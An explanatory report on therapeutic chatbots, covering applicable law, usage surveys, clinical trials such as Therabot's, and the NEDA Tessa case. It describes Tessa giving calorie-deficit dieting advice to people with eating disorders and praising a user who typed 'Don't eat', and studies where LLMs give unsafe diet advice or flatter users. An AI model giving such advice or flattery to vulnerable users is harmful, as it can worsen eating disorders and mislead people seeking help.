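# Therapeutic chatbots for behaviour change: ethics, law and regulation

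## What therapeutic chatbots are and which laws can apply to them

A therapeutic chatbot is a conversational program meant to help a person change a habit or ease a mental-health problem. The habit may be drinking, smoking, overeating or going to bed too late, and the problem is most often anxiety or low mood. People use these programs through a phone app, a website or a messaging service, usually with no clinician in the conversation. In the past few years, many people have also begun using ordinary AI assistants such as ChatGPT for the same purposes. No single statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom governs all these programs. Which rules apply depends on what the product is, what its maker claims for it and what happens to the person using it.

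Chatbots for behaviour change mostly use methods that existed before them. A chatbot typically starts by having the user set a goal, such as no more than two drinks on a weeknight. It then prompts the user to record what happened, which psychologists call self-monitoring, and takes them through coping skills, such as what to say when a colleague suggests the pub or how to sit out a craving. Many products borrow from two established treatments. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking treatment that teaches people to notice and test the thoughts, and change the habits, that keep a problem going. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of arguing for change. Ebb, a chatbot from the meditation company Headspace, uses motivational interviewing with people whose difficulties fall short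 of a diagnosis, according to *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (2026). Chatbots usually deliver parts of these treatments rather than a full course that starts with an assessment, and clinical trials have only begun to measure how well those parts work without a therapist.

### Scripted replies and generated replies

A rule-based chatbot replies only with text that people wrote and approved beforehand. The user taps a button or types a message, and the software sorts this input into one of a fixed number of categories, each linked to a particular passage. The software can choose the wrong category and so send the wrong passage.

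A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text. It composes each reply anew, one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by its probability given the conversation so far. A company that builds a therapeutic chatbot with an LLM often starts from another firm's general model, known as a foundation model. The company then adds written instructions about tone and limits, perhaps trains the model further on example conversations, and puts filters around it. These steps change how likely each reply is, but the company still has no list of the replies users will get. Gardiner and Mutebi (2025) note in *AI and mental healthcare*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, that rule-based systems can be more predictable and transparent but are less adaptable.

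Suppose the user of a drinking app types, "Six last night. I'm done with this." A rule-based chatbot classifies the message as "over the limit" and returns an approved passage, perhaps saying that one heavy night does not undo a good week and asking where the user was. The reply is harmless but slightly beside the point. "Done with this" could refer to the drinking, the app or being alive, and the script cannot distinguish between these meanings. An LLM may well reply with a question about which was meant, as a good counsellor would. Given the same message again, it may instead congratulate the user on the decision and suggest stopping drinking completely that day. That reply reads well but is dangerous for someone who drinks heavily every day, because sudden withdrawal from alcohol can cause seizures.

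A clinician can read every passage in the rule-based version before it goes on sale, but testers can only sample what the LLM version might say. If n independent test conversations produce no dangerous reply, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. So 3,000 clean conversations support a claim of fewer than one dangerous reply per 1,000 conversations. A product that handles 100,000 conversations a day could meet that standard and still produce almost 100 dangerous replies daily. Even this bound holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model stays the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, raised the possibility that the model changes in a briefing for its outside advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). It said that products with "unbounded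 outputs" may rest on foundation models that are not themselves medical devices and that change rapidly. A chatbot could therefore behave differently after testing even if its maker had not changed its own code.

### Purpose-built, general-purpose and companion chatbots

Makers also offer these products for different uses. Purpose-built chatbots, such as Ebb and Wysa, are designed from the outset for mental health or behaviour change. Some National Health Service (NHS) services in the UK have adopted Wysa. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are LLM products offered for any use. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.ai, play a friend, partner or character in a lasting relationship with the user.

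It is not always clear which products count as therapeutic chatbots, and researchers classify them differently. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, lists both Replika and the CBT chatbot Woebot as products marketed explicitly for mental health support. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) treats Replika as a companion app. The FDA acknowledges that the mixture of medical devices and wellness apps (products that encourage a healthy lifestyle without claiming to treat a disease) has also confused people who may not know the difference.

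Much of the law depends on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker gives it, as shown by the maker's claims, the product's design or how the maker distributes it. The intended use of a general-purpose chatbot does not change just because someone confides in it about depression. Gardiner and Mutebi therefore put general-purpose apps that people use for unintended mental-health purposes in a separate category from tools for the NHS and from the less regulated wellbeing apps.

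### How many people use them, and why

General-purpose chatbots account for most of the use. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey from February 2026, 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. In the same survey, 20% said they use them for information about diet and fitness, which bears just as directly on behaviour change.

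Younger people do this more. For *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the research organisation RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. Among the chatbot users, 63% had told nobody. The advice was somewhat or very helpful according to 92% of them, though the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. The question covered Character.AI as well as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, so the 19.2% figure includes both companion and general-purpose products.

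Far fewer people in the United States have used purpose-built chatbots than general ones. In West Health-Gallup's *AI tools used*, only 2% of respondents had ever used a mental-health chatbot or app, compared with 51% for general conversational tools. Even that 2% includes Replika, which the pollsters gave as an example alongside Wysa.

British figures run higher. The government's AI Security Institute reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% of the 2,028 people it surveyed had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants made up nearly six in ten of these uses, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy*. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* puts the figure for bots designed as friends or romantic partners at 5%,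 but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of everyone or only of users. *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a separate poll, commissioned by the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Among those users, 66% named general-purpose products and 29% named specialised ones such as Wysa or Woebot. Taken at face value, that means about one UK adult in nine has used a purpose-built chatbot, five times the American share. Wysa's place in the NHS may explain a little of the gap, but looser wording probably explains more.

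All these figures depend heavily on wording. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* reports that 22% of US adults have used AI for mental-health or emotional support, half of them in the past 30 days. Ueda found that 35% used it weekly, but in a commercial online panel of people aged 18 to 49 that does not represent the country. A survey across 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the pollster Ipsos, covered by Euronews (2026), found more than six in ten. These surveys cannot all have measured the same thing. A fair estimate seems to be between a tenth and a fifth of US adults, with a higher share in the UK if casual companionship counts.

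Ueda classed 5.5% of the survey panel as heavy chatbot users, a group that included people who used them daily or for an hour at a time on three or four days a week. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being in this group, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the suicidal thoughts or the heavy use came first. Even so, chatbot makers should expect some of their users to be at risk, whatever the product is for.

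People turn to software partly because care is scarce. In the United States, 137 million people, 40% of the population, live in areas with an official shortage of mental-health professionals, according to the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) in *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025). Supply in those areas meets about 27% of need, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*. HRSA also reports that 48% of the roughly 62 million adults with a mental illness in 2024 received no treatment, and that the average wait for services is 48 days. Access in England is more mixed. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, counted 396,802 children and young people still waiting for a first contact with community mental-health services in the three months to January 2026. Yet in NHS England's *NHS Mental Health Dashboard*,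 88.5% of people who finished a course of NHS talking therapy had started it within six weeks, though this figure excludes everyone who gave up or never began.

A shortage of therapists is probably not the main reason people use chatbots, though. Many users would not have booked a therapist even if one had been available. When Mental Health UK asked users for their reasons, 41% cited ease of access, 24% cited long waits, and 24% said they were uncomfortable talking to friends or family. Of the 29.5 million American adults whose mental illness went untreated in 2024, only about 6.1 million felt that they needed treatment and were not getting it, according to HRSA.

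### What a human therapist brings

People who see a therapist have several protections. In the United States, therapists must complete training and pass examinations to get a state licence, which a licensing board can take away. Digital Watch's *Is AI therapy safe, effective, and ethical?* notes that therapists must keep what patients say confidential except to prevent serious harm. Under supervision, therapists review difficult cases with a colleague, including cases where a patient has grown attached in a way that hinders treatment. Professional insurance provides money to compensate patients injured by bad treatment. Before treatment starts, therapists should also obtain informed consent, which means that the patient agrees freely and understands what the therapist will do and what the risks are.

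A chatbot may come with none of these. Some companies supply substitutes, such as clinicians who review conversations or a contract that limits who sees them, but users have to check each product for them. The commercial incentives also differ. The Mental Health Foundation, a UK charity, warns in *What is the role of AI in supporting good mental health?* that companies may record and use what people type, especially into free tools, and that AI products, unlike therapy, can be designed to foster dependency.

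The comparison can be unfair to chatbots, since many users would realistically have no therapist otherwise. It also varies by country. In the UK, anyone may call themselves a counsellor or psychotherapist, though the law reserves titles such as "clinical psychologist" for people on a register. Still, patients know where to take a complaint about a registered professional.

### Five bodies of law

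The protections that come together with a human therapist fall under separate bodies of law for a chatbot, each with its own enforcers. If an app advertised, "Our AI therapist is proven to treat depression, and everything you tell it stays private," nearly every phrase would raise a different legal question.

| Body of law | The question | Words in the advertisement that raise it | Who mainly enforces it |
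|---|---|---|---|
| Device law | What is the product for? | "treat depression" | The FDA in the US; the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in the UK; national authorities in the EU |
| Professional licensing | Who may treat people? | "therapist" | State licensing boards in the US; professional regulators in Europe |
| Consumer protection | Is the claim true? | "proven" | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in the US; consumer authorities in Europe |
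| Data protection | What may the company do with disclosures? | "stays private" | Data protection authorities in the EU and UK; a patchwork of federal and state bodies in the US |
| Liability | Who pays for harm? | None: the question arises when someone is hurt | Courts, when an injured user or a family sues |

Several of these laws can apply at once, and a product that falls outside one can still be subject to the others. If the company replaced "proven to treat depression" with "supports your wellbeing", its app might no longer be regulated as a medical device and might count as a wellness product instead, but its privacy promise would still have to be true. The FDA's most demanding rules have so far applied to few of the products people use. Most mental-health apps on sale are wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled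 medical devices, none of them for mental health.

Liability differs from the other four because it applies after someone has been harmed. A negligence claim depends on a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. Digital Watch states that there is no duty of care with AI therapists, which is true of the software but may not be true of the company behind it. How far a company's duty extends is much less settled than it is for a therapist and patient. UK law offers a second route through the product-liability rules of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Gardiner and Mutebi list among the laws relevant to these tools. Where the fault lies depends partly on how the chatbot produces its replies. If a scripted chatbot gives harmful advice, someone wrote and approved those words, but if an LLM does, the injured person's lawyers have to locate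 the fault in how the company trained or tested the model, in a warning it left out, or in a weak crisis protocol (the steps a chatbot takes when a user shows signs of suicide risk or other immediate danger).

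## Tessa: an eating-disorder chatbot that gave dieting advice

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it gave weight-loss advice to people asking about eating disorders. Psychologists had designed Tessa as a rule-based chatbot and tested it in a randomised trial, with encouraging results. By the time people complained about the advice, the company that ran Tessa had added a feature that composed new answers.

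### From helpline to withdrawal

NEDA had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. On 31 March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the helpline's volunteers by email that NEDA would close it and turn to Tessa. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reported that NEDA cited legal liability and long waits. Former staff called the closure union-busting. By 24 May the helpline was taking no new calls or messages, and Wells (2023) reported on NPR that the move to Tessa would follow in June.

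Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what Tessa told Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood. Maxwell asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and its list included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa advised losing 1 to 2 pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The psychologist Alexis Conason got similar replies. AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice* reports that they included a suggestion to measure body fat with calipers.

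NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in her screenshots. About 2,500 people had used the chatbot by then. Maxwell pointed out, in a post that Gizmodo covered, that outsiders cannot tell how many of those users received the same advice.

### What the vendor had changed, and who knew

Tessa ran on software from Cass, a mental-health chatbot company formerly called X2AI. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company's 2022 "systems upgrade" included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. From then on, a user who asked something outside the script could get an answer that no clinician had read.

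Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both statements could be true, since a contract can allow upgrades in general without anyone at the charity hearing about a particular one. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's design, seems not to have known either. Days before the withdrawal, Fortune (2023) still quoted her as saying that Tessa was "not an open-ended tool".

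NEDA had earlier warnings. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorders charity. They showed Tessa urging her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with healthy ones. That wording soon disappeared. Rauws says it was scripted and unrelated to generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA itself reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means.

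If Rauws is right about the first incident, removing the generative feature would not have been enough to make Tessa safe. His account of the second would mean that someone at NEDA had seen that feature's output months before Maxwell did, perhaps without realising where it came from.

### What the trial tested

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a programme of eight short conversations adapted from an online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The original course worked better with a human moderator, but moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, and the researchers wanted something cheaper. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022) randomised 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot (352 women) or a waiting list (348) and followed them for six months.

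| Outcome, chatbot against waiting list | At 3 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | d = −0.20 (p = 0.03) | d = −0.19 (p = 0.04) |
| Acceptance of thinness as the ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | d = −0.29 (p = 0.003) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high (95% CI 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (95% CI 1.26 to 3.59) |

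Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 is small by convention. The last row is the most striking, though the researchers wrote only that the chatbot "may" reduce the onset of eating disorders.

Dropout is a serious weakness of the Tessa trial. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 trials and found an average dropout of about 22% in the chatbot groups. It lists the Tessa trial among six in which more than half of the chatbot group dropped out. Women who found the conversations useless or upsetting may well have been the most likely to leave, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it was. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, told the medical news site MDedge that the design was "very preliminary", because comparison with a waiting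 list shows only whether a chatbot is better than nothing.

Even a flawless trial of Tessa could not have shown that the version Maxwell used was safe, because its replies were no longer the ones the researchers had checked. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how they read transcripts at least monthly, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, and rewrote the replies that went wrong. In one serious failure, a user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and the script called it "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident. The team fixed many such passages and found only minor errors in the last months of the review. But the review could not cover answers that a generative feature composed two years later. Chan and colleagues had warned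 that regular review must continue even after a program is "finalized", because any change can introduce new faults.

Tessa's users also differed from the trial's participants. The researchers had excluded anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder, even a mild one. After the trial, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA would offer Tessa to people who screened positive as well as to those at risk. She called this "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen". So even the original scripts would have reached people on whom nobody had tested them. The trial also did not compare Tessa with a helpline volunteer, the comparison that mattered to callers in May 2023. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and the chatbot were separate and had "become conflated".

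### Advice that depends on who is asking

The advice Maxwell received is ordinary weight-loss advice. A deficit of 500 calories a day comes to 3,500 a week, the traditional rule of thumb for losing a pound. Slimming clubs have set similar targets for decades, and Maxwell recognised the advice from Weight Watchers, where she was sent at the age of 10. It might help a middle-aged man whose doctor has told him to lose weight, but for someone with anorexia a daily number can become another rule to obey and then to beat. A reviewer could not tell whether the sentence was safe without knowing who would receive it. The same is true of "weigh yourself every morning" and "keep a food diary", which are standard self-monitoring techniques.

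A behaviour-change coach therefore has to find out whether a user has an eating disorder, and the user may not be able to say. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safer for Whom?* that people with eating disorders often experience restriction as progress towards a personal goal rather than as a symptom. Asking "Do you have an eating disorder?" on the first screen will miss many of them.

A validated questionnaire does better but still misses cases. The one the Tessa researchers used to exclude people detects about 90% of anorexia cases but only 55% of purging disorder cases. A company that relies on screening alone should therefore expect some of the people it meant to exclude to be among its users from the start. It also has to repeat the questions, because a dieter who is well at first may develop an eating disorder later.

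Excluding people only helps if there is somewhere to send them. The researchers referred women who screened positive to NEDA's treatment directory and its helpline, which NEDA closed in 2023. They have since built a separate chatbot to steer such people towards treatment. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues tested it in *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*.

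Escalation triggers need to fit the illness. Tessa's crisis module was triggered by phrases suggesting suicide or self-harm. When one user wrote that negative talk about her body was "only hurting myself", the module asked whether she had thought of taking her life and kept her in a loop until she gave up. When another user was asked for a healthy eating goal and typed "Don't eat", the module did not activate and the script praised the user. The team later replaced the praise with thanks for thinking about the question, but they acknowledge that this still left the answer unaddressed. A useful trigger for eating disorders would respond to fasting, purging or a very low target weight by bringing in a person. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a rule-based chatbot for 60 people awaiting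 treatment, which included a risk alert to staff.

The last safeguard is to bar the chatbot from certain topics. Wang and colleagues argue against blanket refusal because it treats ordinary questions about food as signs of illness and denies people useful guidance. That is a good argument for a general assistant, but a much weaker one for an eating-disorders charity. The charity's chatbot could decline to give anyone calorie targets or weight-loss goals, and the few visitors who wanted a diet could easily find one elsewhere. A commercial weight-loss coach has to give this kind of advice, so it depends far more on screening and escalation.

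### How language models answer questions about dieting

Many people ask general-purpose chatbots about diet and fitness, but these chatbots usually have no screening questionnaire. Chatterjee and Rascoe reported for NPR on 6 December that the chatbots' answers could make eating disorders worse (*People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, 2026).

Wang and colleagues, who include Fitzsimmons-Craft, put 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three recent models that anyone can download, first alone and then with 16 invented user profiles. Another LLM graded the replies. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the model saw only the question, even though many questions contained slang or goals that a specialist would recognise. Stating an eating disorder in the profile raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Body size had a larger effect, with replies to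 users with a low body mass index scoring about 15 points safer than replies to users with a high one in two models, and 25 points safer in the third. Heavier people with eating disorders, whose illness is already easy to overlook, therefore got the least protection. These results may understate the risk, because a clinician who checked a sample found that the grader understated risk more than twice as often as it overstated it.

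Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, tested three smaller and older models on 11,712 constructed prompts. An eating-disorder clinician on the team rated 268 replies and judged 44.7% safe. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because about three-quarters of the sampled prompts were written to include a risky request, a disclosed illness or a misleading story. The results for innocuous prompts, such as asking what to eat today, are more worrying. The clinician marked about 30% of the advice from two of the models as unsafe, against 4% from the third. When users gave no sign of illness but asked for something restrictive, such as a 1,000-calorie day, 71% of the advice was unsafe in all three. Some replies opened with a warning and then supplied the diet.

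Neither team tested the paid products that most people use. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (2025) tested ChatGPT, with researchers posing as teenagers. ChatGPT gave sensible advice about balanced meals mixed with tips such as drinking water to avoid snacking. A review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (2026), is more favourable, and describes models answering concerns about symptoms with empathy and clinically appropriate content. These findings are compatible, because a question about bulimia symptoms indicates that an eating disorder may be involved, while a request for a meal plan usually does not.

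### What each party could have been expected to do

Cass had the clearest duty because it was the only party that certainly knew about the change. Whatever the contract allowed, a vendor that switches on generated answers in a product for people at risk of eating disorders should tell the client plainly beforehand and leave the feature off until the client agrees. It should also keep records that show who received which answers. Regulators are now considering how to control such updates in medical devices, but Cass and NEDA could have agreed on a notice period without a regulator.

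NEDA chose the audience and put its name on the product. It could have insisted on approving changes and tested the chatbot before sending the helpline's callers there. The test need not have been elaborate. Maxwell's opening question was about the most predictable one a visitor could ask, and Conason got much the same diet advice, so the fault was probably not rare. Ostroff's complaint then gave NEDA a specific reason to check the chatbot's answers. Chan and colleagues estimated that their own transcript review took no more than 60 hours over six months, which a national charity could have managed.

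By 2023 the researchers had the least control over Tessa, and their published advice to keep reviewing it was sound. But it is fair to ask why they welcomed its extension to people their trial had excluded. If they had briefly stated which version they tested, on whom and under what supervision, NEDA could have held Cass to those conditions.

### The cost of taking it away

Withdrawing a flawed tool also harms people who have nothing else. Chan and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of people who develop eating disorders receive treatment. By June 2023, NEDA's visitors had lost both the helpline and the chatbot. "What are you doing with all those people?" Ostroff asked. Thompson pointed to a screening tool, a map of resources and programmes still in development.

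This argument is stronger against closing the helpline than against withdrawing Tessa. The trial suggests that the original chatbot helped women at risk a little, but nobody had shown that the altered version helped, and on 30 May nobody could predict what it would tell the next visitor. NEDA was right to switch it off that day. Keeping it off indefinitely is harder to defend, since Cass could have disabled the generative feature and the researchers could have rechecked the scripts. Rule-based chatbots remain workable in this field. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one over its first six months of public use.

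## Therabot: what clinical trials show about benefit and safety

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States built Therabot, a therapeutic chatbot, on an LLM. Unlike Tessa, it composed its own replies from the start, including during its trial. In that trial, published in NEJM AI in March 2025, people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder improved more with Therabot than on a waiting list. Staff read every message and stepped in 28 times. Trials of other chatbots have since given mixed results and were too small to show how often a chatbot seriously harms someone.

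### How the researchers built and tested it

Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth began work on Therabot in 2019. The team trained early models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but their replies were unsafe or ineffective, according to the FDA's summary of a meeting of its advisers in November 2025. The team then wrote its own training material, invented conversations in which a therapist treats a patient with CBT. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist worked on these, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, puts the total effort at more than 70 specialists and 100,000 hours. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson said that more than 90% of replies from earlier versions had followed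 good therapeutic practice.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers sorted participants into groups for major depression, generalised anxiety and high risk of an eating disorder. Participants reported their own symptoms, and those in the eating-disorder group did not have an established disorder, although Dartmouth's announcement describes everyone as diagnosed. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to receive access to Therabot and 104 to an eight-week waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four more.

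After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form scored from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also fell significantly more with Therabot, and all three advantages remained at eight weeks.

News coverage of the trial tends to give larger numbers. Dartmouth reported average falls of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare Therabot users with their own starting scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. At four weeks, depression among people on the waiting list had improved 43% as much as it had among Therabot users.

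About 95% of the group given Therabot tried it, and on average they each sent 260 messages over 24 days and spent a little more than six hours using it. They also rated their therapeutic alliance with it, meaning trust and a sense of working together, about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Jacobson compared the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial cannot support that comparison because nobody in it was assigned to a therapist, and Heinz and colleagues call for a future trial against in-person therapy of similar length. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's advisers that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental-health treatment. That seems too dismissive of a randomised trial with a clear result, though a single trial against a waiting list is weak evidence for calling something a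 treatment.

### What the staff were there for

A separate program, called a classifier, sorted messages by risk. When it detected signs of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, the app showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. Staff also reviewed all messages in near real time and assessed participants' risk themselves when necessary. The team kept the conversations on servers that met the US health-privacy law HIPAA and never trained the model on them, so a participant's disclosure could not resurface in a reply to someone else.

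Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, for instance when Therabot gave medical advice. Staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages that users sent, which is a good record for an LLM. They intervened over safety once for every seven people in the group, although the same person may have needed help more than once. At this rate, a company with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 interventions over a period as long as the trial. Its staff would have to read about 25 million messages to find these cases the way Dartmouth did.

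Therabot's result doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot sold without such staff, because the trial tested a chatbot and a clinical team together. Without the team, the participants who prompted those 15 interventions would have had only a button to press, and the 13 bad replies would have gone uncorrected. The benefit for depression might well remain without staff, since they intervened in only a small share of the conversations, but the safety record would not. Even the benefit may not extend to a product with different training data, since the laboratory's own early models performed badly. Michael Heinz, the trial's lead author, said in 2025 that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeated that these systems can endanger users in a crisis if no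 clinician oversees them.

### Why the comparator matters

A trial's comparator is whatever the other group gets. Four kinds are common in chatbot research, and each answers a different question.

| What the other group gets | What the trial can show |
|---|---|
| A place on a waiting list | Whether the chatbot is better than waiting |
| Usual care | Whether the chatbot adds anything to the care people already receive |
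| Another app, or a workbook | Whether this product is better than a cheaper or simpler one |
| A human therapist | Whether the chatbot could stand in for a therapist |

People on a waiting list may put off helping themselves because they know that treatment is coming, which makes the chatbot look more effective than it is. They may also get better on their own. *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, randomised 102 adults to a psychodynamic chatbot, a CBT chatbot or a waiting list for four weeks. Symptoms fell by 0.79 standard deviations with the psychodynamic chatbot and 0.72 with the CBT one, but they also fell by 0.54 on the waiting list. Neither chatbot was significantly better than waiting at that point, and only the psychodynamic one was significantly better a month later.

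*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial designed to measure what a chatbot would add to the care a health service already provides. Some patients on an NHS talking-therapy waiting list in London received Wysa for 12 weeks, while everyone in the trial continued with standard care.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial comparing a therapy chatbot with another app or a workbook. The trial randomised 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores to Limbic Care, a CBT app with an LLM chatbot, or to a digital workbook with the same CBT exercises. Several of the researchers work for Limbic, which makes the app, so they had an interest in a favourable result.

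| Over six weeks | Limbic Care (322 people) | Workbook (209 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7, scored 0 to 21) | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |
| Reported any adverse health event | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| Serious adverse events | None in the trial | None in the trial |

People spent nearly four times as long with the chatbot but felt no better than the comparison group. The researchers first planned a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a product is worse than its rival by more than a set margin, but analysed the data as a test of superiority. The results therefore give no sign that the chatbot was better, but they do not formally prove that the two were equal. A later statistical check found that the depression and anxiety results were about six times as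 likely if there was no difference between the two as if there was one. Users who chose the app's guided therapy sessions had larger falls in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated.

Other trials compare one chatbot with another. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared two versions of Woebot over two weeks. 81 people used a version with generative elements and 79 used the rule-based version, with generated text the only planned difference. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This design suits the present market, where the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is often a general-purpose one.

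In at least one large trial, a chatbot outperformed face-to-face treatment, but that treatment had no measurable effect on anxiety. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that researchers randomised 995 distressed university students to a chatbot, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. ReachMD calls the product only a "conversational AI platform", so it may not have been an LLM. Anxiety scores ended 2.17 points lower with the chatbot than with group therapy and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list, so the latter two groups scored almost the same.

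*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyse the same trial, adds that 56.5% of chatbot users who began with clinical levels of anxiety no longer had them afterwards, compared with 10.4% in group therapy. That is an advantage for these students, but individual CBT with a good therapist would be a much harder test for the chatbot.

### What the trials show when pooled

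*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis that combined the results of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. Depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more with a chatbot than in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), but a more cautious calculation gave an interval that included zero. For anxiety, the difference was 0.14 and not statistically significant. PHQ-9 scores in the Limbic trial had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 0.21 standard deviations is roughly one point on that scale. This is less than a third of Therabot's advantage over its waiting list. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months, and most reported little about safety.

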